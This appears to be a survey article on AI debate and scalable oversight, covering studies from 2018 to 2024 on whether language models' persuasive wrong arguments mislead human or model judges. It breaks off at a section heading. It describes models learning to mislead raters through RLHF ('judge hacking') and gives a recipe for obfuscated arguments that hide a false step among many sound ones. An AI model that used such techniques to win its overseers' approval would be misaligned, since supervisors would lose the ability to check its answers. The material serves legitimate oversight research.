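# Persuasive but incorrect arguments from language models and the judges they mislead

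## How researchers test whether a wrong argument misleads a judge

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write fluent arguments for wrong answers. Since 2018, researchers have studied how such arguments affect a *judge*, the human or model that has to decide whether an argument is right. They pick questions whose answers they already know, have a model (or sometimes a person) argue for a wrong answer, and count how often the judge believes it. This work is part of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that their supervisors cannot fully check.

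### Why approval can reward a wrong answer

Developers use judges' verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model by trial and error so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish the correct answers a developer wants from what the training measures. Human raters are short of time and make mistakes, so their ratings only approximate correctness. The reward model in turn approximates the raters, and training directly raises only the reward model's score.

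Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with a language model. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, developers rely on both human and AI ratings where no program can check an answer, as in creative writing or the design of scientific experiments. Human raters remain part of the process. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Sonnet 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve the company's models.

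Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that raters' preferences can reflect an answer's length, its persuasiveness or its agreement with their own views, as well as its correctness. A model optimized for higher ratings may therefore get better at convincing raters without getting more answers right. Winning approval by exploiting a judge's errors is usually called *judge hacking*.

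### The experiment, step by step

Most of the experiments follow the same plan. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) describe it in unusual detail in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They started with QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long stories, and chose science fiction, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, so that judges were unlikely to know the plots. They kept only the questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong. For each question, they kept two of the four options, the correct answer and the wrong one that earlier readers had marked as the most tempting.

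Each speaker then receives one of the two answers and tries to convince the judge that it is correct. Khan and colleagues gave both speakers nearly identical instructions and did not say who had the correct answer, because a model that learns it is on the wrong side may concede, which makes the judge's task trivial. In real training, nobody would know which speaker had the wrong answer.

Only the speakers can read the story. Over three rounds, they write short arguments and may quote the text. A program compares each quotation with the story and marks exact matches, so the judge knows that at least those words appear in it. The judge reads the transcript, picks an answer and usually gives a confidence level. The researchers then compare the judge's answer with the correct one.

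Human judges also need a reason to report what they really believe. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, scored each judge with the formula

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Leaving the charge for extra rounds aside, a judge who put 90% on the correct answer loses about 0.15 points, one who put 50% on it loses 1 point, and one who put 10% on it loses about 3.3. Under this rule a judge does best on average by stating an honest probability. The charge discourages judges from prolonging a session until the speakers have revealed most of the story.

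The answer key is the artificial part of the design, because it would make more sense for a developer who had one to train on it and drop the judge, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They use mathematics problems but keep the answers out of the judge-based training, consulting them only to see where the judge goes wrong. The problems stand in for work without a key, such as summarising long documents or open-ended research, though how well they do so is debatable. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, observed in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the experiments used questions with clearly right or wrong answers, whereas many real questions are less clear-cut.

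### Debate, consultancy and the comparisons around them

In *debate*, two speakers argue for opposing answers before a judge. In a common variant, one model, the proposer, offers a solution and another, the critic, assesses or attacks it. Both methods give someone other than the judge the job of finding flaws, and both depend on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Speakers may write simultaneously in each round or take turns. Taking turns lets the second speaker answer the argument the first has just made.

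In *consultancy*, a single speaker, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. The answer is wrong half of the time, and the judge can often ask questions. Michael and colleagues introduced the set-up as a worst case of RLHF, in which the rater cannot check the claims and the expert sometimes tries to mislead. They conceded that a real model may well be right more than half of the time, but the even split makes consultancy comparable to debate, where one of the two answers is always wrong. They also doubled the consultant's word limit so that the judge received the same amount of text per round in both set-ups.

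Researchers compare the judge's score with two reference points. For the *baseline*, the judge sees the question and the options but no arguments. For the *upper bound*, the judge sees everything, including the source text. Suppose a judge scores 50% at baseline, 90% with the source text and 75% after a debate. The debate has closed (75 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 62.5% of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound. This percentage is called the *performance gap recovered*.

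In a newer design, researchers question the same judge twice instead of using a separate baseline. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, record each judge's answer and confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the arguments. They also arrange for about half of the judges to start from a false belief about the topic. This lets them count the judges whom the arguments corrected separately from those whom the arguments persuaded to give up a correct belief.

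How much a study's result shows depends on the comparison it reports. Showing that debate beats consultancy is a modest achievement. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) remark in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that it amounts to showing that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half of the time. Beating a judge who works alone is also easy when the text is hidden, because any speaker who quotes the story provides information that the lone judge never had.

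### Two ways of making a judge weaker

In these experiments, researchers handicap the judge to imitate a future in which supervisors know less, or reason less well, than the systems they supervise.

Researchers can hide the source text from the judge. This design, called *information asymmetry*, works with any judge, including the strongest model available, and it forces the judge to depend on the speakers. It tests whether a judge can infer the truth from evidence that interested parties have selected. However, the judge may be able to follow the reasoning and would often answer correctly with access to the story. The setup resembles an executive reading a summary more than a person supervising a more capable system. The design also relies heavily on verified quotations. Without them, as Khan and colleagues note, the speaker for the wrong answer could invent an alternative plot and the judge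 could not discover it.

Alternatively, researchers let the judge see the evidence but choose a less capable judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue about mathematics, logic and science before judges as weak as Gemma 7B, a small open model. In the 2026 training experiment, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class argues before the smaller Flash Lite. This setup mimics a company using its previous model to supervise the training of its next one. Carro and colleagues use Claude Opus 4.5 as the speaker. Their judges are weaker models and people without expertise in the topics, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules).

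A capability gap between speaker and judge is closer to the situation that worries researchers, but it is harder to control. If the judge can solve the problem unaided, it may ignore the transcript, and the experiment measures the judge's own skill. If the judge is too weak, it may not be able to use even a good argument. Elasky and colleagues therefore have both models in every pair attempt the problems alone, to confirm that the speaker is stronger.

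Geoffrey Irving, one of the originators of AI debate, described the general difficulty to Quanta Magazine with a question: "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" A judge who can handle a speaker who has read more may still fail against one who reasons better. A small model's performance as a judge also doesn't establish how people would fare against a speaker that surpasses every human expert, which Kenton and colleagues listed as a key uncertainty in 2024.

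### What an accuracy of 75% can conceal

*Judge accuracy* is the share of cases in which the verdict matches the known answer. Suppose that a judge hears 100 consultants who argue for the correct answer and 100 who argue for a wrong one, and accepts 90 of the former and 40 of the latter. The numbers are invented. The judge is right about 90% of the correct consultants and 60% of the wrong ones, so accuracy is (90 + 60) / 2 = 75%. The *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, is 40%. Wrong consultants succeed two times in five, and nobody could tell that from the 75%, because very different judges arrive at the same average:

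| Invented judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Middling | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| Suspicious | 60% | 10% | 75% |

When these judges supply the reward for training a model, the suspicious judge often withholds reward from good answers, which slows learning. The trusting judge regularly rewards bad answers, which Elasky and colleagues argue teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

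Accuracy also depends on the mix of correct and incorrect arguments. If the consultant is right nine times in ten, as a good assistant might be on easy questions, the trusting judge scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%, despite being as easy to fool as before. A judge who accepted everything would score 90%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use this in a thought experiment about OpenTrust, an imaginary procedure in which the speaker chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. With a mostly truthful model, the procedure yields high accuracy without any oversight.

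Their remedy is to measure how much better a speaker does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false).

Here p_true and p_false are the probabilities that the judge gives to the speaker's answer when the speaker argues for the true answer and the false one, respectively. If they are 0.9 and 0.4, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.81. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and a lie is rewarded as much as the truth. Other researchers replace accuracy with statistics that penalise a judge for defaulting to one verdict. Kenton and colleagues (2026), for instance, use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for right and wrong verdicts on both correct and incorrect answers.

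*Persuasiveness* is how often the judge picks the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is true. For the consultants before the trusting judge, it is (90 + 40) / 2 = 65%. Calculating it doesn't require an answer key, so a developer can optimise persuasiveness on tasks where accuracy is impossible to measure.

Researchers need to measure a judge's confidence separately. If a developer discarded every verdict below 75% confidence, this would remove all 40 of the trusting judge's mistaken acceptances if the judge was 55% sure of them, but none if it was 95% sure. A judge is *well calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the verdicts it holds with 80% confidence are correct. Something like confidence can also be used as the reward. Kenton and colleagues sample their judge model eight times per answer and set the reward to the share of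 favourable votes, so six votes out of eight give a reward of 0.75.

Confidence figures from different studies do not always mean the same thing. Wen and colleagues had their human judges choose from five confidence levels, from 0% to 100%, and set the payments to discourage choosing the middle one. They warn against treating the answers as true probabilities.

### Assigned falsehoods, mistakes and lies

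In most of these experiments, a model argues for a wrong answer because the researchers assigned it, which is closer to advocacy than to lying. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chose, so it can make an honest mistake by choosing a wrong answer and defending it. A model lies only if it asserts something it believes is false in order to make the judge believe it. Showing that the answer was wrong and the judge was misled is not enough to establish that the model lied. Researchers calculate the false positive rate the same way whether the model was assigned the wrong answer, made an honest mistake or lied.

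Assigning a model the answer it must defend limits what an experiment can show, because developers train most models to be honest, and such a model may argue poorly for a false answer. High judge accuracy is then due more to weak arguments than to the judge's skill. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge assuming that current models can imitate honest and dishonest speakers reasonably well when prompted to.

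Wen and colleagues have another concern about this reliance on instructions. Researchers can deliberately induce misleading behaviour with a prompt or doctored training data, but it might also emerge from ordinary training not meant to produce it. In principle, this could happen without any intention to deceive, as long as convincing wrong answers can earn a reward.

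## First tests of whether truth wins an argument, 2018 to 2023

Research on AI debate began with *AI safety via debate*, in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) of OpenAI proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge and rewarding the one the judge prefers. Their case depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as a hypothesis to test separately in each setting. Their evidence was a toy experiment with images, because the dialogue systems of 2018 were too weak to hold a debate.

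### Why a lie should be hard to defend

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposes a game in which two AI speakers choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie. The judge picks the speaker who gave the most true and useful information. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, as the paper claims, a speaker trained on this game should learn to tell the truth, because its opponent can expose false statements.

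Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One speaker proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who decided partway through could have been wrong because they lacked a fact that the next speaker supplies. The exchange ends when one speaker has no reply left that would change the judge's mind.

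A complete comparison of Alaska and Bali would cover many topics, such as weather, beaches and prices, with counterarguments to every point. The debate follows a single path through this tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues argue that one path is enough if both speakers always choose their strongest reply, since a speaker with a better argument elsewhere would have used it. They compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate a professional's moves can still count the score at the end and conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player. But this reasoning requires both speakers to be skilled. If the honest speaker overlooks the best reply, the judge may conclude that there was none.

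Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives the idea a precise form. Replace the human judge with a program H that runs quickly, meaning that its number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, the program can answer only the questions that it can work out itself, H(q). With one speaker, who supplies a supporting text x, it can also answer questions of the form

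∃x H(q, x),

or "is there an x that H accepts?". Whether a puzzle has a solution is a question of this kind. With an opponent, who may reply with any text y, the form becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or "is there an x that H still accepts whatever the reply?". Every further turn adds another layer. If the number of turns may grow with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge settle every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

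Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can manage this. Suppose a speaker claims that there are 80,000 primes below one million, when the real number is 78,498. The speaker must also say how many lie below 500,000, which splits the claim into two halves, at least one of which must be wrong. The opponent names a wrong half, the speaker splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check without counting anything. However, the opponent has to know which half is wrong in every round, and the proof assumes that both speakers have unlimited computing power.

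### Guessing a digit from a few pixels

Irving and colleagues trained a judge, a small neural network, to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST image collection using only four or six bright pixels picked at random. Two speakers who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, then took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose whichever pixels helped their case but could not falsify any. Both speakers were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, so the experiment approximated perfect play.

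| Pixels the judge sees | Random pixels | Debate, liar may switch digits | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages are the share of images on which the judge chose the true digit. In the third column, any mistake by the judge counted as a win for the liar, who could steer towards a 3 or an 8 depending on how the game went. In the last column, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it. With four pixels, this commitment accounts for more than two thirds of the improvement. The experiment therefore supports the 2018 claim mainly for lies that stay fixed. A person arguing in ordinary language can shift position much more easily than a program that has named a digit.

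The comparison with random pixels also somewhat overstates the benefit of debate. The honest speaker chose half of the pixels, and well-chosen pixels tell a judge more than random ones even without any rebuttal. The rules of evidence affected the results too. Speakers could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest speaker could not disprove an 8 by pointing to a dark gap where the 8 should have had a stroke. Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

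The team built a website where two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If one player says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, the other might answer that the green is a blade of grass, but then has to explain why there is no green above or below it. The team found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but had only played it informally.

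### Questions on which the liar has the advantage

On some questions, debate favours the wrong answer even with an ideal judge and no false statements. Kovařík and Carey (2019) showed this in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* with a mathematical model they call *feature debate*. The world is a long list of facts, and the question is about a quantity that depends on some of them. Two speakers name their answers and then each reveal one fact per round, for N rounds. They never misstate a fact, on the assumption that the judge could check it and punish them. The judge updates correctly on each fact but ignores that the speakers selected it. Each speaker's reward depends on how much closer their answer is than the opponent's to the judge's final estimate.

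If the answer depends on at most N facts, the honest speaker is guaranteed to win a debate of N rounds, because they can reveal all the facts alone, one per round. With one more relevant fact, this guarantee disappears. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if ten facts are all true, which they are, and the judge initially gives each a 50% chance. In three rounds, the honest speaker can establish three facts. If the opponent spends those rounds on irrelevant facts, the judge is still unsure of the other seven and puts the probability of "yes" at (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%. The claim that a long computer program contains no errors similarly depends on many facts all being true.

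Other questions leave the judge uncertain until the end. If the question is whether an odd number of the ten facts hold, the judge is still at 50% after nine have been revealed. When most facts are unlikely to hold, the judge instead swings confidently from one side to the other, agreeing with whoever spoke last. A dishonest speaker can also stall by raising an obscure problem whose solution is just as obscure. The judge's estimate drops sharply when the problem comes up and recovers only after the honest speaker uses one or more turns to explain the solution. With enough such problems, the debate ends before the honest speaker has made a case.

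Debate does better when each fact is an independent piece of evidence about the answer. The judge's belief, written as log-odds (the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no"), is then a simple sum:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence for − evidence against.

Both speakers present their strongest evidence first, and it makes no difference who begins. Suppose the judge starts at zero, the evidence for "yes" has strengths 2, 1, 1 and 1, and the evidence against has strengths 2 and 0.5. All the evidence together gives 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, a probability of about 92%. After one round the judge is at 2 − 2 = 0, or 50%. The probability rises to 62% after two rounds, 82% after three, and the correct 92% after four. If the debate stops early, the judge's total is off by the difference between the total strengths of the evidence each side has left.

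Kovařík and Carey also prove a bound for debates in which each argument reveals only one binary digit of one fact. If each fact matters at most half as much as the one before, the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L is roughly the most by which the answer can vary. After sixteen rounds, the error is at most L/16, even though the judge has not seen all the relevant facts.

One of their results is that a debate is probably not tracking the truth if swapping the order of the speakers changes the outcome a lot. In the digit game with six pixels, order mattered more when the liar did not have to commit, and the honest speaker also won less often. Without commitment, the honest speaker won 67.4% of games when moving first and 81.5% when moving second. When the liar had to commit, the figures were 87.4% and 90.4%.

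### Arguments in which nobody can find the mistake

People arguing in ordinary language have more ways to mislead than the model allows. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the answers well, while the judges found the questions confusing. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

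Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very capable and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest speakers ignored questions or pretended to misunderstand them. Sometimes they divided the problem in a misleading way and then made claims that were all individually true. In response, the team required speakers to break their arguments into short claims and limited each new round to one disputed claim. But a claim limited to 250 characters is often ambiguous, and the dishonest speaker could later choose whichever meaning was convenient.

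To prevent that, the team introduced *cross-examination*, which lets a speaker question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made an earlier statement. The copy doesn't know what has been said since, so a liar has to fix all the details in advance or risk contradicting it. Software can be copied easily, but human players needed workarounds such as teams of two. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped. By then they had replaced statistical comparisons with quick trials among themselves, so their evidence lists tricks that worked but doesn't show how often judges fell for them.

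The new rules did not stop *obfuscated arguments*, which Barnes and Christiano named in *Debate update* in 2020. An obfuscated argument has a few false steps among a great many sound ones. Both speakers know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither of them, not even the one who built the argument, knows where the false steps are.

In an invented example, a speaker defends a wrong answer with ten subclaims, all of which have to be true. Each subclaim rests on ten smaller claims, and each of those on ten single steps, which makes 1,000 steps, one of them false. An honest opponent may challenge only one branch at each level and has to guess which, so the chance of reaching the false step is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.1%. Otherwise, the judge examines a sound step and the wrong answer survives. The chance of finding the flaw rises only in proportion to the number of steps checked. A judge who checked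 100 different steps would have a 10% chance of finding it, and a 90% chance would take 900.

Suppose another speaker defends a true answer with 1,000 sound steps, and a dishonest opponent insists that there must be an error somewhere. The judge sees almost the same thing in both cases: a long argument, a critic who cannot say what is wrong with it, and a step that turns out to be fine. A judge who trusts every argument that survives this test will also accept the wrong answer, while one who distrusts them all will reject the true answer.

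Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for constructing misleading arguments. The speaker picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest speaker would assert and be substantial enough to support the answer. The speaker argues for it, then repeats the procedure. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that six of them are all true is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. The argument then almost certainly contains a false assumption, from which a wrong conclusion follows easily. The speaker does not need to know whether the answer is right.

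The team's simplest illustration uses a huge number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors. A dishonest speaker claims it has none, because no prime factor lies below some number X and none lies above it. One of those statements must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which could also find the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. A judge might learn to distrust this trick, but the physics arguments were harder to dismiss. The team could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and the honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two honest argument trees had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. To side with the honest speaker on the final claims, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident.

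This considerably weakens the 2018 argument for debate. The opponent in the prime-counting game wins because it always knows which half is wrong, and a real opponent may not know. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is reliable only for arguments that are small enough to search, or robust enough that a few errors do not overturn them. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

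### Betting on the size of a doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, replied with a design in which the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. One model, the *prover*, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, assigns probabilities to the subclaims. The prover then picks one subclaim to expand and states whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They continue until they reach a step that a human can check. If the prover has called the probability too low, its reward in this last round is

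reward = t − p,

where t is 1 if the step is true and 0 if it is false, and p is the estimator's probability. If the prover has called the probability too high, the sign is reversed. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Earlier rounds work in a similar way but use the estimator's next set of probabilities in place of the human verdict, which penalises an estimator that contradicts itself.

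In the example with 1,000 steps, an estimator that detects a wrong answer without locating the error can give each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true. At the next two levels, it assigns 99% and 99.9%. If the prover bets that 99.9% is too low, it gains 0.001 in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the step is sound and loses 0.999 in the remaining case. Its average gain is 0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0, so it cannot profit from a flaw that it cannot find. The only other reward depends on whether the prover's answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate, and the prover can gain nothing there if the estimator is certain that the answer is wrong.

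Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth, and that it can do so without vastly more computation than the prover. But the estimator's size depends heavily on q, the number of subclaims in each split. Their bound contains the factor 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so arguments have to split each claim into only a few subclaims.

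To win, an honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and its argument must be *stable*. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε, for some small number ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4. An argument whose ten subclaims must all be true has ρ = 10, because if each has a 10% chance of being wrong, it can be certain that at least one is wrong. The number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal grows as ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, the drug argument needs on the order of 4³ = 64 debates, while the ten-subclaim argument needs 10³ = 1,000, which is no better than guessing where the flaw is.

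The estimator can defeat a wrong argument whether or not it is stable, but it also defeats correct arguments that the prover cannot put in a stable form. In the example, the obfuscated argument no longer wins, but the honest argument with 1,000 sound steps also loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. The correct arguments that lose may include mathematical proofs, which they suggest checking with software such as Lean. The main theorem in an earlier version of their work contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

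The theory also assumes that training brings both models close to their best strategies. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with small Llama models on QuALITY, the story questions described earlier, and report that the assumptions did not hold. The provers' subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. In a sample transcript, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, although it could read the story. Its accuracy stayed around 60% during training, with no clear upward trend. The prover hardly changed from its starting point and mostly earned negative rewards. Larger models replaced humans as the final judge, and their verdicts were too noisy to teach the prover much.

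Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training adjusts a model, and they argue that the failure is not just a matter of scale. Their evidence for that is thin. Most of the work used a model with one billion parameters, the largest model had eight billion and trained for about 120 iterations, and they list limited computing power among the likely causes. They also trained the estimator directly on correct labels for the subclaims, whereas the original design rewards it through the game. Their results show that small models fail to learn the game, which they say does not refute the theory. They did not test obfuscated arguments, or whether a capable model would learn the game and then resist obfuscation.

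### Written arguments did not help readers in 2022

The OpenAI team had set aside the question of whether judges do better with a debate than without one. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues at New York University took it up in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read stories from QuALITY and argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The bonus was 50 cents for a wrong answer and 10 cents for a correct one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

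The judges were 194 crowd workers. They could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. Some saw nothing else, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the quotations and the arguments. The researchers had selected the tempting wrong answers in different ways and report the accuracies separately, hence the ranges:

| What judges had for 90 seconds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
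| Story | 62.5% to 70.2% |
| Story and quotations | 72.3% to 74.0% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 67.7% to 71.7% |

Judges benefited from the quotations but not from the arguments. In a survey of 91 of the workers, 51 said they used the arguments and 21 said they ignored them, often after an argument had misled them. Neither group was more accurate than the other. Ten extra words in an argument made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, and an extra quotation made them about 4.2 points more likely, whether or not the answer was right.

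Parrish and colleagues suspected that the null result occurred because the two arguments for each question did not refer to each other. In a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had professional writers add a rebuttal to each argument. They also chose better judges, the top 16 of 32 in a trial, and allowed them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges could now abstain. One payment scheme made it worth answering if they were at least 60% sure, and a stricter one if they were at least 75% sure.

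| Final judgment | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations, 60% rule | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| With arguments and rebuttals, 60% rule | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Story and quotations, 75% rule | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| With arguments and rebuttals, 75% rule | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under the 60% rule, judges were right 72.8% of the time after the first arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain this, because two people who rated a sample of the arguments from 1 to 10 gave an average above 7, and arguments for correct answers scored higher than those for wrong ones. Judges apparently got what they needed from the story and the quotations, and the arguments added little.

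### Live debate beat a lone consultant in 2023

A year later, Michael and colleagues at the same university reported that debate did help. Nineteen people, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team, served as both speakers and judges. Judges could not read any of the story. In a debate, two speakers wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns, with up to 750 characters each, of which 250 could be verified quotations. The judge could question them after each round and decided when to stop. The team compared debate with consultancy and ran both with human speakers and with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

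| Speakers and set-up | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Judges' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy is narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). The best accuracy anyone could expect was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. Human debate was the only setting in which the average judge scored better than −1, the score for immediately answering with 50% confidence under the scoring rule described earlier.

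Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues reviewed the mistaken verdicts and found that in 52% of the consultancy cases, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. Among the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest speaker had left out important evidence in 46%, the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%, and the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before anyone could reply, in 25%. Each set of percentages is based on only about 25 mistakes. Judges were also overconfident. In human debates, verdicts they held with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time.

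GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer and 74% when it defended a correct one. Its lies were easy to spot, and judges still suspected it of lying when it was honest. It also debated poorly. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was material it had already used, compared with 3% for human debaters. The team suggested that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest might partly explain the weak lies, and acknowledged that they might not have refined its instructions enough. The following year, Khan and colleagues optimised models for persuasion on the same kind of question.

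Michael and colleagues see a trend in the four accuracies. When skilled people argue instead of GPT-4, accuracy rises from 78% to 84% in debate and falls from 80% to 74% in consultancy, as one would expect if an opponent helps more when speakers are better at deceiving. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but two kinds of speaker are too few to establish a trend, and neither GPT-4 result differs significantly from either human result. Debate's failure to help with GPT-4 is also specific to the models of 2023. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, find that debate between current models beats consultancy once the judge is capable enough.

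### What changed between 2022 and 2023

Better debaters may well have helped turn a failure into a success, but the two sets of experiments also addressed different questions. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped judges who already had some access to the story and saw quotations for both answers. These judges did well even without arguments. Leaving out abstentions, judges under the 60% rule were right 81% of the time when they saw only the story and quotations, and 78% of the time when they also read arguments and rebuttals. In 2023, judges had no story and depended entirely on the speakers. A talk about the project, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives 50%, the accuracy of a pure guess, as the starting point for both debate and consultancy, so these judges had much more to gain from a good argument.

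The 2023 experiment also used a different baseline. It compared debate with consultancy, which is easier to beat than a set of quotations chosen from both sides. Nobody in the 2023 experiment judged from the quotations alone, so its results are compatible with those of 2022. An opponent may help mainly by bringing up passages that a dishonest consultant would hide, with the arguing around those passages mattering less. The amount of quotation cannot explain the difference between debate and consultancy, since consultants revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, but the content of the passages might.

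Several other things changed between 2022 and 2023. The 2023 speakers were mostly practised debaters who answered each other and the judge directly, while the 2022 writers produced fixed texts and never learned what the judge was unsure about. Judges in 2023 could keep asking questions, reported probabilities instead of picking a side, and learned the correct answer after every session, so they could improve over several months. The questions were also harder, because the team kept only those that required more than a sentence or two of the story. The consultancy sessions started in June 2023, four months after the first debates, with a partly different group of people. The team's additional checks supported the main result, but no experiment from these years tested the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the live exchange, the speakers' skill or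 the judge's lack of access to the story.

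## What happened when models were optimised to persuade, 2024

GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly in the 2023 experiments that they revealed little about how a skilled liar would affect a judge. Between November 2023 and January 2024, Khan and colleagues made language models progressively more persuasive and measured judges' accuracy, using the hidden-story design described earlier. As the models became more persuasive, judges' accuracy rose in debate but fell in consultancy. The strongest speaker was GPT-4-Turbo, a late-2023 model from OpenAI, and developers have since released several generations of stronger models.

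### Picking the most convincing argument

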